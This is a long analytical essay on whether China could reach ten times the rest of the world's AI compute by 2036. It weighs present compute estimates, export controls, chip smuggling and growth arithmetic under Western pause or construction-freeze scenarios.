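# Whether China could reach ten times the AI compute of the rest of the world within a decade

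## The claim and the present balance of AI compute

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models. The United States has most of it. American firms, led by Nvidia, design the leading chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The United States and its allies also restrict sales to China of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data). Together, these rules are called the export controls. China has responded by using its own chips, most of them Huawei's, and foreign chips that it buys, smuggles or rents. As of late 2026, China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

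Some people in the debate on slowing AI fear that this balance will flip, and that by the end of 2036 China could have ten times the AI compute of all other countries combined. The compute ratio, *r*, is China's total divided by everyone else's. China's share of the world total is then *r* / (1 + *r*), so a ratio of 10 means a share of 10/11, or 91%. A share of one tenth corresponds to a ratio of 0.11. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put the American advantage over China at about ten to one in total computing speed, and growing. For the claim to come true, China would have to reverse that advantage and lead not just the United States but all other countries combined by ten to one.

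### Who makes the claim, and why

No original published statement of the tenfold figure has been found, in the 2026 arguments about pausing AI or elsewhere, and it may be the extreme form of a vaguer worry. The closest public statement came from Elon Musk, who said on a podcast in January 2026 that on current trends China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI compute, investingLive reported. His reasons were that electricity was becoming the scarce input and that China would "figure out the chips". In the reported remark, he gave no multiple or date. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, responded that Musk was giving a personal assessment influenced by the constraints he faces in the United States.

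The worry comes up most often as an objection to slowing AI in the West. Scott Alexander's readers debated it on Astral Codex Ten under a post about a mutual pause between the United States and China. One wrote that China might accept a verifiable pause now because it is behind in compute and in chip factories (fabs), but that a pause that doesn't limit chip production would let it catch up. Another imagined China building fabs during the pause, then starting to cheat two, four or ten years in, once the American lead had shrunk. A third argued that if China is behind and gaining, its reasons to sign are strongest today.

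The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, went further and argued that Beijing wants international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. On this view, American firms would obey the rules, and the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms did not. The institute supports this with historical analogies to Germany under the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet nuclear arms control. These analogies make cheating plausible but do little to support the tenfold claim. A country could perhaps hide a few large data centres, but hardly the 91% of the world's AI compute that a tenfold lead implies. China would have to build such a lead openly, either under an agreement that did not limit chip production or while the West alone held back.

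*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends such an agreement, under which Washington and Beijing would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research on algorithms but allow data centre construction to continue, so it is fair to ask who would end up with the hardware if the deal collapsed. Some participants in the discussion of the plan would rather have both sides destroy their advanced fabs and chipmaking machines because, they argue, governments can police physical objects better than ideas.

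Others share this fear without having a pause in mind. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that the United States cannot match China's scale alone. China's protected home market supplies demand, and its vast production capacity can meet it. Rhodium Group recommends that the West pool its own demand and production. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are tightening in the United States while China mobilises to close the gap.

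None of these arguments depends on a factor of ten. A defender of the American lead would already be wrong if China drew level, and Rhodium's case for pooling demand would also hold at that point. The tenfold version is a much stronger claim, and its plausibility comes from the weaker ones.

### Stock, additions and units

Much of the disagreement about how far behind China is comes from people measuring different things. Some measure the stock, which is all AI compute in working order at a given date. Others measure yearly additions, which are what a country installs in one year, without subtracting the old chips it retires. The claim that China could reach ten times the compute of the rest of the world is about the stock. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and China has 10 of them. If China installs 90 of the next 100 units, it has installed nine times as much as everyone else,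 but its share of the stock is still only half.

Estimates of who holds the world's AI compute go out of date quickly because the total is growing so fast. According to *AI chips*, a regularly updated dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At a steady rate of growth, chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, so a share measured a year ago covers only about 40% of today's total.

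Counting chips is a misleading way to measure AI compute because chips differ so much in computing power. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip cut down to comply with the export controls, but together these equal fewer than 225,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2022. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, so that Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips can be added together.

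Comparing countries in H100-equivalents compares only the arithmetic speed of their chips, as rated by the manufacturers. It leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. The H20 counts as about 15% of an H100, yet it has so much memory bandwidth that it may well be the better chip for serving a finished model to users. Epoch AI has since built a separate index for that kind of work, which shows capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit speed alone.

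AI compute is also measured in gigawatts, the unit that energy planners and data-centre builders prefer. A gigawatt of AI capacity means chips and servers that together draw one gigawatt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power draw of 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts. This implies a rough conversion rate of at most 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for the hardware of the time, and the rate changes every year as chips improve.

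Chip efficiency also differs between countries. China is not allowed to buy the newest machines for printing circuits, so its chips are made with older processes and do less work for the same electricity. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compared Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's B200, both released in 2024, and found that the Huawei chip is about three times slower and does about half as much 16-bit arithmetic per joule. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 910Cs, with a higher power bill and harder engineering to make so many chips work together.

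Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that 50 gigawatts of mostly Chinese chips in 2029 would be worth about 20 gigawatts of American ones. If that ratio held, ten times the gigawatts of the rest of the world would give China only four times the compute, and ten times the compute would take 25 times the gigawatts. Patel's figure is a spoken estimate for chips that do not exist yet, but the measured gap between the 910C and the B200 is of the same order.

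### How much China has now

The newest estimate is Epoch AI's from October 2026, which combines trade records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. AI chips from before 2022 add little to today's total, so these figures are roughly each country's share of all existing AI compute by location.

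Older, often repeated estimates put China's share higher. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, China about 15%, and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, even if smuggling continued at the same pace and China produced more chips. A survey of over 500 AI supercomputers found a similar split, and Carnegie reported that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The American share has hardly changed, as the project expected, but China's has fallen if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

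Bernstein, an investment research firm, put China's AI compute in 2025 at 14% of the American level, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. That is 10% of the world total if the United States has 72% of the world's compute. Bernstein's estimate therefore agrees with Epoch AI's 10%, provided Bernstein meant the total stock and not a year's additions, which UDN leaves unclear.

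Patel's figures are explicitly for new capacity. In August 2026 he said that China accounted for under 10% of the watts then being added in AI data centres, and the United States for 70%. In 2022, by his account, China was adding 30 to 35% of the world's new compute and the United States 45 to 50%. He attributes the change partly to export controls and partly to American investors' greater willingness to bet on start-ups. Because he counts watts and Chinese chips do less computing per watt, China's share of new computing power is smaller than its share of new electricity demand to the extent that it uses Chinese chips.

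The most detailed count is the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every chip that Chinese firms had obtained by any route. He estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 14% of the worldwide total of about 20 million. But just over a million of those are in other countries, where Chinese companies rent them. Excluding them leaves 1.8 million, or 9% of the worldwide total.

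A good part of the spread depends on which compute counts as China's. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the data centre counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by access. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset counts by ownership and does not track use. By that measure, five American cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Location seems the right measure for the tenfold claim. Washington or the host government could cut off a Chinese company's access to rented chips in Malaysia, so a claim about a world where the two sides no longer trust each other should not rely on those chips.

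| Estimate | Date | What it counts | China's part | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Stock of advanced AI chips | 15% of the world | 0.18 |
| Bernstein, via UDN | 2025 | AI compute, set against the US alone | 14% of the US level | about 0.11 |
| ChinaTalk, with rented chips | about end of 2025 | Access, in H100-equivalents | 2.8 of 20 million | 0.16 |
| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | about end of 2025 | Location, in H100-equivalents | 1.8 of 20 million | 0.10 |
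| Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | August 2026 | Additions, in watts | under 10% of the world | under 0.11, for additions |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Compute delivered since 2022, by location | about 10% of the world | 0.11 |

The ratios in the last column are arithmetic from each source's figures, and Bernstein's takes the American share from Epoch AI.

The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, works from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also arrives at a total near 2.8 million. Corvino and his co-author compared results only after finishing, but the agreement gives limited support for the total because Corvino had to assume what fraction of China's chips is busy at a given moment. He used 20%, from a plausible range of 10 to 30%. The estimate varies inversely with that fraction, so it could be anywhere from about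 1.9 million at 30% to 5.6 million at 10%.

An official Chinese figure provides a looser check. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000.

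The world total is also uncertain, though less so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming chips are switched on three months after sale. Such a delay affects both China and the rest of the world, so it changes the ratio only slightly.

From this evidence, the best estimate of the ratio for compute inside China seems to be between 0.10 and 0.12. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

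### Where China's chips came from

Zakaria's count splits the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China into 904,000 from Chinese chip companies, about 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggling.

Legal imports are the best documented because the sellers publish accounts. Chinese firms bought about 198,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first export controls in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips to comply with each new limit. The A800 and H800 had slower connections between chips but nearly full computing speed, and China bought about 237,000 of them before Washington restricted them in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20 until Washington stopped its sale in April 2025. The legal total is uncertain by only about a fifth either way.

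Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute at the median estimate and most of it at the top of the range. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it listed public allegations of chips that left legitimate channels or went missing, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases dominate the list: employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by the volume each might handle.

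The least certain input to these estimates is the share of smuggling that goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80%. ChinaTalk's lower estimate uses a different mix of chips, with fewer from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. The two estimates are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because both build on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The estimates are also sensitive to individual cases. The Supermicro case alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade statistics do support the existence of a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

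Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller firms supply the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed.

The label "domestic" overstates what Chinese industry has made, however. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that, after the controls came into force, TSMC made over 2 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies acting for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the firm at the centre of the affair, and says it has complied with the rules. Patel thinks that even in 2026 China mostly relies on smuggled chips, these TSMC-made dies and memory from South Korea's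 Samsung. For a forecast, this reliance matters more than the size of the stock, because a stockpile obtained through intermediaries runs out. China's own fabs would have to supply nearly all of a tenfold lead, and they have produced less so far than the figure of 904,000 suggests.

Rented capacity is the least certain item. Zakaria's median estimate is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Most of this capacity is in South-East Asia, and the largest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with Oracle. The rented chips are often better than any that Chinese firms can legally buy at home. Zakaria doubts that they are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. One reader objected that China's restrictions on taking user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

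### The H200 and the rules of November 2026

A change in what Nvidia may sell to China is the obvious way for the country's stock of AI compute to jump in the short run. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department followed in January 2026 with case-by-case licences. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when they passed through the country. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

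Few chips got through at first, and in July 2026 a US official still called the sales minimal. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Chinese regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, UDN reports, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called users who refused domestic chips traitors. Several large internet companies did obtain about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more accumulated in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

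On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The day before, the Trump administration had also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips remotely, with rules to keep the chips out of foreign data centres that serve those companies. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures but did not name any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

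By rated speed, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, a third of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. A single decision to admit them all would have added that much to the Chinese figure, but would have raised the compute ratio at the end of 2025 only from about 0.10 to about 0.13.

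## How fast China would have to grow to reach ten times the rest of the world

One-off sales like those of the H200 barely change the ratio of China's AI compute to the rest of the world's. To raise that ratio from 0.11 to 10, China's stock would have to grow faster than everyone else's for many years. Most of the figures below are calculated from inputs in named sources, which don't make these calculations themselves.

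### The growth gap

Let *c* be the factor by which China's stock multiplies in a year, and *w* the same factor for the rest of the world. If both stay constant, the ratio after *t* years is

*r*ₜ = *r*₀ × (*c* / *w*)ᵗ

where *r*₀ is the ratio at the start. A ratio of 10 is about 91 times a ratio of 0.11, and the tenth root of 91 is 1.57. So for ten years running, China's yearly growth factor has to be 1.57 times everyone else's. In a year when the rest of the world doubles its stock, China has to more than triple its own.

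The starting ratio has only a small effect on the required factor, again because of the tenth root. If China started at half the estimated ratio, the factor would rise only from 1.57 to 1.68. The AI Futures Project's 15% share for China, a ratio of 0.18, would lower it to 1.50. Resolving the dispute over how much compute China has today therefore wouldn't settle the tenfold claim.

Chip quality enters the formula through the starting ratio. If the 0.11 were a ratio of gigawatts, and a Chinese gigawatt did 0.4 times the work of an American one (Patel's figure for 2029), the ratio of compute would be 0.044 and the required factor 1.72. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's current share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, which implies that a Chinese gigawatt does about 0.4 times the work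 of a foreign one. From a 5% share, the required factor is 1.69.

China's share of the world's new AI capacity fell from about a third in 2022 to under a tenth in 2026, by Patel's count. This means that the annual growth factor of China's additions was only about 0.7 times that of everyone else's. The formula uses stocks rather than additions, but the stock follows additions quickly when most of it is a year or two old. For the claim to come true, the ratio would have to rise from 0.7 to 1.57 almost immediately and stay there for a decade.

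If China's compute grew at a constant rate relative to the rest of the world's, it would reach parity about halfway through the decade, near the end of 2031. Going from 0.11 times the rest of the world's compute to 1 is a ninefold rise, and going from 1 to 10 is a tenfold one. Europe 2031 expects China to have about 15% of the world's AI gigawatts by then. To get from 11.5% to 15% in five years, China would need an annual growth factor about 1.06 times everyone else's. If that forecast is roughly right, nearly the whole rise to ten times would have to happen in the second half of the decade.

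The formula fixes only the ratio between the two growth rates, so the growth China needs depends on how fast the rest of the world grows. China must multiply its present stock by 91 if the rest of the world's stock stays constant, and by 91 times the rest of the world's own multiple if it grows. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimated that AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 for the same estimate. Epoch AI's more recent figure, for chip sales since 2024, is 2.5 times a year. The table applies the factor of 1.57 to several growth rates.

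| Yearly growth factor of the rest of the world's stock | Growth factor China needs | China's stock after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (construction freeze) | 1.57 | 91 |
| 1.25 | 1.96 | about 850 |
| 2.5 | 3.9 | about 870,000 |
| 3.3 | 5.2 | about 14 million |

Nobody expects the growth rates in the last two rows to continue for ten years, for either side. Europe 2031 puts the world's annual growth factor at 3.4 in the past, 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031. It attributes the fall mainly to a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. At 1.25, China would still have to almost double its stock of compute every year.

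### Extrapolating from a small base

A LessWrong commenter came close to deriving the tenfold claim under *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post about a Huawei system that links 384 of the company's AI chips. The commenter argued that the United States would be unlikely to keep its lead by slowing down. To illustrate this, the commenter supposed that China uses no smuggled chips and increases its production of compute fivefold every year indefinitely, while the United States increases its own by half every four months, a rate taken from the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The commenter called the supposition flawed and did not calculate a ratio.

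Growth of 50% every four months multiplies compute by about 3.4 a year. If the rest of the world's compute grew at that rate while China's grew fivefold a year, the ratio of China's compute to the rest of the world's would rise by a factor of about 1.48 a year, or 51 over ten years. Starting from a 15% share, China would end up with about nine times the compute of the rest of the world. It would have just over ten times the compute of the United States alone, which had a 75% share when China had 15%. These two growth rates are enough to produce the tenfold claim, though it is unknown whether the claim arose this way.

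A ratio of nine hides implausible absolute numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Fivefold growth every year for ten years would multiply that by 9.8 million, to 8.6 trillion in 2036. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, that data centre runs 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. At that efficiency, the chips made in 2036 alone would draw 18 million gigawatts. Even if chips became a thousand times more efficient, they would draw 18,000 gigawatts. Europe 2031 estimates that all the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026. American output would also have grown about 190,000-fold by 2036, and the ratio looks almost reasonable because the two implausible increases largely cancel out.

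Fivefold annual growth is less far-fetched over two or three years, because new factories can expand output that quickly when they start from almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it could make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, that could rise to 12 to 18 million in 2030, roughly quadrupling each year.

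The base also determines how large a multiple looks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. That roughly fits a base of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese memory alone, since Nvidia's output is almost 200 times as large. But Nvidia's output is only about 25 times Huawei's total for 2026, which includes chips with stockpiled and smuggled parts, so the claim doesn't fit that base. Starting from the lower figure makes the growth multiple about eight times as high for the same factories.

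A more serious problem is that such extrapolations can slow one side's growth and not the other's. Suppose the rest of the world's growth factor fell to 1.25, as Europe 2031 expects by 2031, while China kept multiplying its own stock by five. From a 15% share, China would reach a ratio of ten in under three years. But the limits that slow a mature industry usually slow a young one too, once it has grown. Another commenter in the same thread made a more careful case, though only for China overtaking the United States and not for a tenfold lead. The commenter gave China a serious chance of doing so after 2030, because by then it might have its own EUV machines while American companies run short of power.

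### An example in gigawatts

Yearly additions are more informative than a compounded growth rate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel forecast that the world would add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. Each year adds roughly 20 gigawatts more than the year before, so the growth rate of yearly additions falls from 67% in 2027 to around 35% in 2029. He called 80 gigawatts in 2028 an upper bound and said it was hard to predict anything more than four years out.

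Patel also agreed that the world would have over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Subtracting the 50 gigawatts added in 2027 and the 70 added in 2028 leaves about 80 at the end of 2026. If a tenth of that is in China, the rest of the world has about 72 gigawatts.

Patel expected China to have 30 gigawatts or less in 2028, with new domestic chips accounting for 5 to 10 gigawatts that year as the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT expand. The host asked whether China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, and Patel called that completely reasonable, although some of the chips might be foreign. This is the least certain number in the example, because the host suggested it and because it would mean that China's share of the world's additions rose from under a tenth to perhaps half within a few years.

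This calculation still takes it at face value. At Patel's quality factor of 0.4, which assumes mostly domestic chips, China's 30 gigawatts at the end of 2028 count as 12 quality-adjusted gigawatts and the 50 added in 2029 count as 20, for a total of 32. The calculation also assumes that no Chinese chip wears out before 2037 and that Chinese and foreign chips improve at the same pace, so a quality-adjusted gigawatt counts the same on both sides whenever it was built.

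Now suppose a construction freeze from the end of 2026. The rest of the world stays at 72 gigawatts, and ten times that is 720. China has seven years, 2030 to 2036, to add the missing 688. If *g* is the yearly growth factor of its additions, then

20 × (*g* + *g*² + … + *g*⁷) = 688

and *g* comes to 1.41. Chinese output would have to grow by about 40% a year after 2029.

Without the freeze, the rest of the world would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2028, which is the world total minus China's 30. Suppose it adds 75 gigawatts a year from then on. This is between the low and high estimates for 2029: the rest of the world would add 40 to 50 gigawatts that year if the 90 to 100 that Patel expects include China's 50, and all 90 to 100 if they don't. At 75 gigawatts a year, it would have 770 by the end of 2036.

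The next table follows a single Chinese build-out, growing 41% a year, under both assumptions.

| End of year | China's additions that year (quality-adjusted GW) | China's stock (quality-adjusted GW) | Ratio under a freeze | Ratio if the others add 75 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20 | 32 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 2031 | 40 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 2033 | 79 | 234 | 3.3 | 0.43 |
| 2035 | 156 | 501 | 7.0 | 0.72 |
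| 2036 | 219 | 720 | 10 | 0.94 |

With growth of 41%, China would have ten times the compute of the rest of the world if the others stopped building, but slightly less than they have if they kept building. To draw level in the second case, it would need growth of 43%. Almost all of the tenfold lead in this example therefore comes from the rest of the world not building.

If the rest of the world keeps building, China would need 7,700 quality-adjusted gigawatts to reach ten times its AI compute. China's output would have to grow by 114% a year from 2030 to 2036. In 2036 alone, it would install about 4,100 quality-adjusted gigawatts, roughly 50 times the world's total AI capacity at the end of 2026. At a quality factor of 0.4, the chips installed that year would draw over 10,000 gigawatts.

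The freeze case is much easier but still requires a very large build-out. In 2036 China would install 219 quality-adjusted gigawatts, more than twice what Patel expects the whole world to add in 2029. Together, its chips would draw about 1,800 gigawatts. China would install more than half of the stock in the last two years, so the outcome is unusually sensitive to delay. If the build-out ran one year late, China would end the decade with seven times the compute of the rest of the world.

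### Changing the assumptions

The base case combines several uncertain numbers. The table shows how changing one of them affects the yearly growth China's output needs after 2029 to reach a ratio of ten by the end of 2036. The last row starts from a different output in 2030, so its growth begins a year later.

| Change to the base case | Growth needed under a freeze | Growth needed if the others add 75 GW a year |
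|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 114% |
| China has twice the stock at the end of 2028 | 40% | 114% |
| The rest of the world has 54 GW, not 72, at the end of 2026 | 33% | 113% |
| A Chinese gigawatt is worth 0.2 of an American one | 61% | 139% |
| A Chinese gigawatt is worth as much as an American one | 15% | 84% |
| Chips last six years | 43% | 96% |
| Chips last three years | 50% | 80% |
| Chips outside China become three times as efficient, Chinese chips do not improve | 73% | 155% |
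| China adds 16 quality-adjusted GW in 2030, not 28 | 61% | 158% |

**Starting stocks.** China's starting stock hardly matters, because it is tiny beside the 720 gigawatts the country needs. The stock outside China matters more under a freeze, because the target is ten times that stock. Estimates of the world total at the start of 2026 range from just over 10 gigawatts (The Decoder) to 30 (Europe 2031) to about 50 (implied by Patel's series), though they probably don't all cover the same equipment. The row with 54 gigawatts uses Europe 2031's total plus Patel's 30 for 2026, less a tenth for China. An even lower total would make the target easier to reach under a freeze but would barely change the other column, where other countries build far more than they start with.

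**Chip quality.** The factor of 0.4 has some support beyond Patel and Europe 2031. Huawei's Horinger site gets about 480,000 H100-equivalents from a gigawatt, while the worldwide average is at most 1.5 million. By that measure, a Chinese gigawatt provides about a third as much compute as the average one.

The newer chips don't obviously improve on this. Epoch AI projects that the next building at Horinger will add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 megawatts by early 2028, or about 270,000 per gigawatt. That is less than a fifth of the worldwide rate, which is why there is a row at 0.2. The comparison somewhat understates Huawei's chips, because H100-equivalents don't count the new Ascend 950's ability to run 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed. AI models increasingly use this coarser arithmetic.

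A freeze could bring about the case in the opposite row, where a Chinese gigawatt is worth a full American one. Patel was comparing Chinese chips with the American chips of 2028 and 2029. If the rest of the world replaced worn-out chips only with copies of what it had in 2026, Chinese engineers would have a fixed standard to match. Epoch AI expects a Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 for the first time in late 2028. That comparison covers only speed per chip, and the Huawei chip may well use more power, so full equality per gigawatt looks like the favourable end of the range for China. Equality would cut the growth China needs from 41% to 15% a year.

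**Efficiency gains.** In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power in a single AI data centre doubles every ten months, and the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Together these imply that the largest sites gain about 43% more computing per watt each year, or nearly threefold in three years. Patel said this year's chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. Nvidia claims a 5.4-fold gain for its new Rubin chips over Blackwell.

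If chip efficiency improves equally on both sides, nothing in the table changes. The row with a threefold gain supposes that a freeze limits gigawatts, that the rest of the world replaces worn-out chips with better ones within its 72 gigawatts, and that Chinese chips don't improve. The target then rises from 720 to 2,160 gigawatts. A threefold gain is modest, since improving 43% a year for a decade would multiply efficiency by 35. Under a limit on power, the rest of the world's compute keeps growing, so China has a fixed target only if the freeze limits computing speed.

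**Chip lifetime.** Estimates range from one year to eight or more. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), estimates a useful life of one to three years, citing heat, electrical stress and the arrival of better chips. In an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, critics of the industry's accounts gave two or three years, while Nvidia defended four to six. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* says six years is becoming the accounting standard. The blogger Sean Goedecke collected evidence for longer lives: Google says it has eight-year-old chips running at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip.

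The low estimates seem too low here. SpaceDaily also reports a Meta study in which 9% of chips failed each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still work after three years and over half after six. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones earn more per watt, but a country trying to maximize its compute would have reason to keep them. Applying the 9% rate to China's chips in the freeze case only raises the required growth from 41% to 45%, because most of the chips would be new in 2036.

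A short chip lifetime makes China's task harder in the freeze column and easier in the other. Under a freeze, the rest of the world replaces the chips that wear out, so its stock doesn't shrink. If it instead adds a constant 75 gigawatts a year and its chips last three years, its stock levels off at 225 gigawatts. That gives China a much smaller target, which 80% growth would be enough to reach. But this result depends on holding the others' additions constant, and companies would have strong reason to build more if their stock stopped growing.

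**China's output in 2029 and 2030.** The last row uses a lower starting point than Patel's. His 20 quality-adjusted gigawatts in 2029 would be about 30 million H100-equivalents at the worldwide efficiency of early 2026, and more with later chips. Epoch AI's optimistic case has Huawei making 12 to 18 million in 2030. If Huawei makes three-quarters of China's AI chips, the upper figure implies about 24 million for the whole country, or 16 gigawatts, compared with the 28 gigawatts China adds that year in the base case. Epoch AI leaves out foreign chips and smuggled memory, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But a build-out that relied on domestic parts would start well below Patel's figure and then have to grow by 61% a year, even if the rest of the world didn't grow.

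China would also need faster growth for each year a freeze is delayed. If the freeze started at the end of 2027, China's compute would have to grow about 55% a year, because the rest of the world would have added another 45 gigawatts by then. If it started at the end of 2028, when the rest of the world would have 170 gigawatts, the rate would be 66%.

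## What it would mean for Western competition to stop

In the gigawatt example above, China gains a tenfold lead only if everyone else stops building, so the claim depends heavily on what "stop" means. People use the word for anything from a laboratory halting a training run to the loss of every advanced chip factory outside China.

### From a training pause to a war over Taiwan

Most people who call for a pause want laboratories to stop training more capable models. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes a pause in which the United States and China slow the training of new AIs but continue inference (running finished models for users). A data centre counts towards a country's compute whether it trains models, serves customers or stands idle, so such a pause would not directly change the compute ratio.

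A pause could slow or speed up the growth of compute outside China indirectly, because part of the money going into data centres is a bet on better models. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expect investors to be scared off. One guessed that announcing the plan, which begins with a temporary shutdown, would cause a stock-market crash 30 to 50% as bad as dismantling the chip industry would. A reader of Astral Codex Ten expected the opposite, that American companies would find more uses for AI at any given level of capability and spend more on compute during a pause. If investors did pull back and the rest of the world added only half of the assumed 75 gigawatts a year from 2029, it would still have 470 gigawatts at the end of 2036. China's 720 quality-adjusted gigawatts in the example would then be 1.5 times as much, a clear lead but far short of tenfold.

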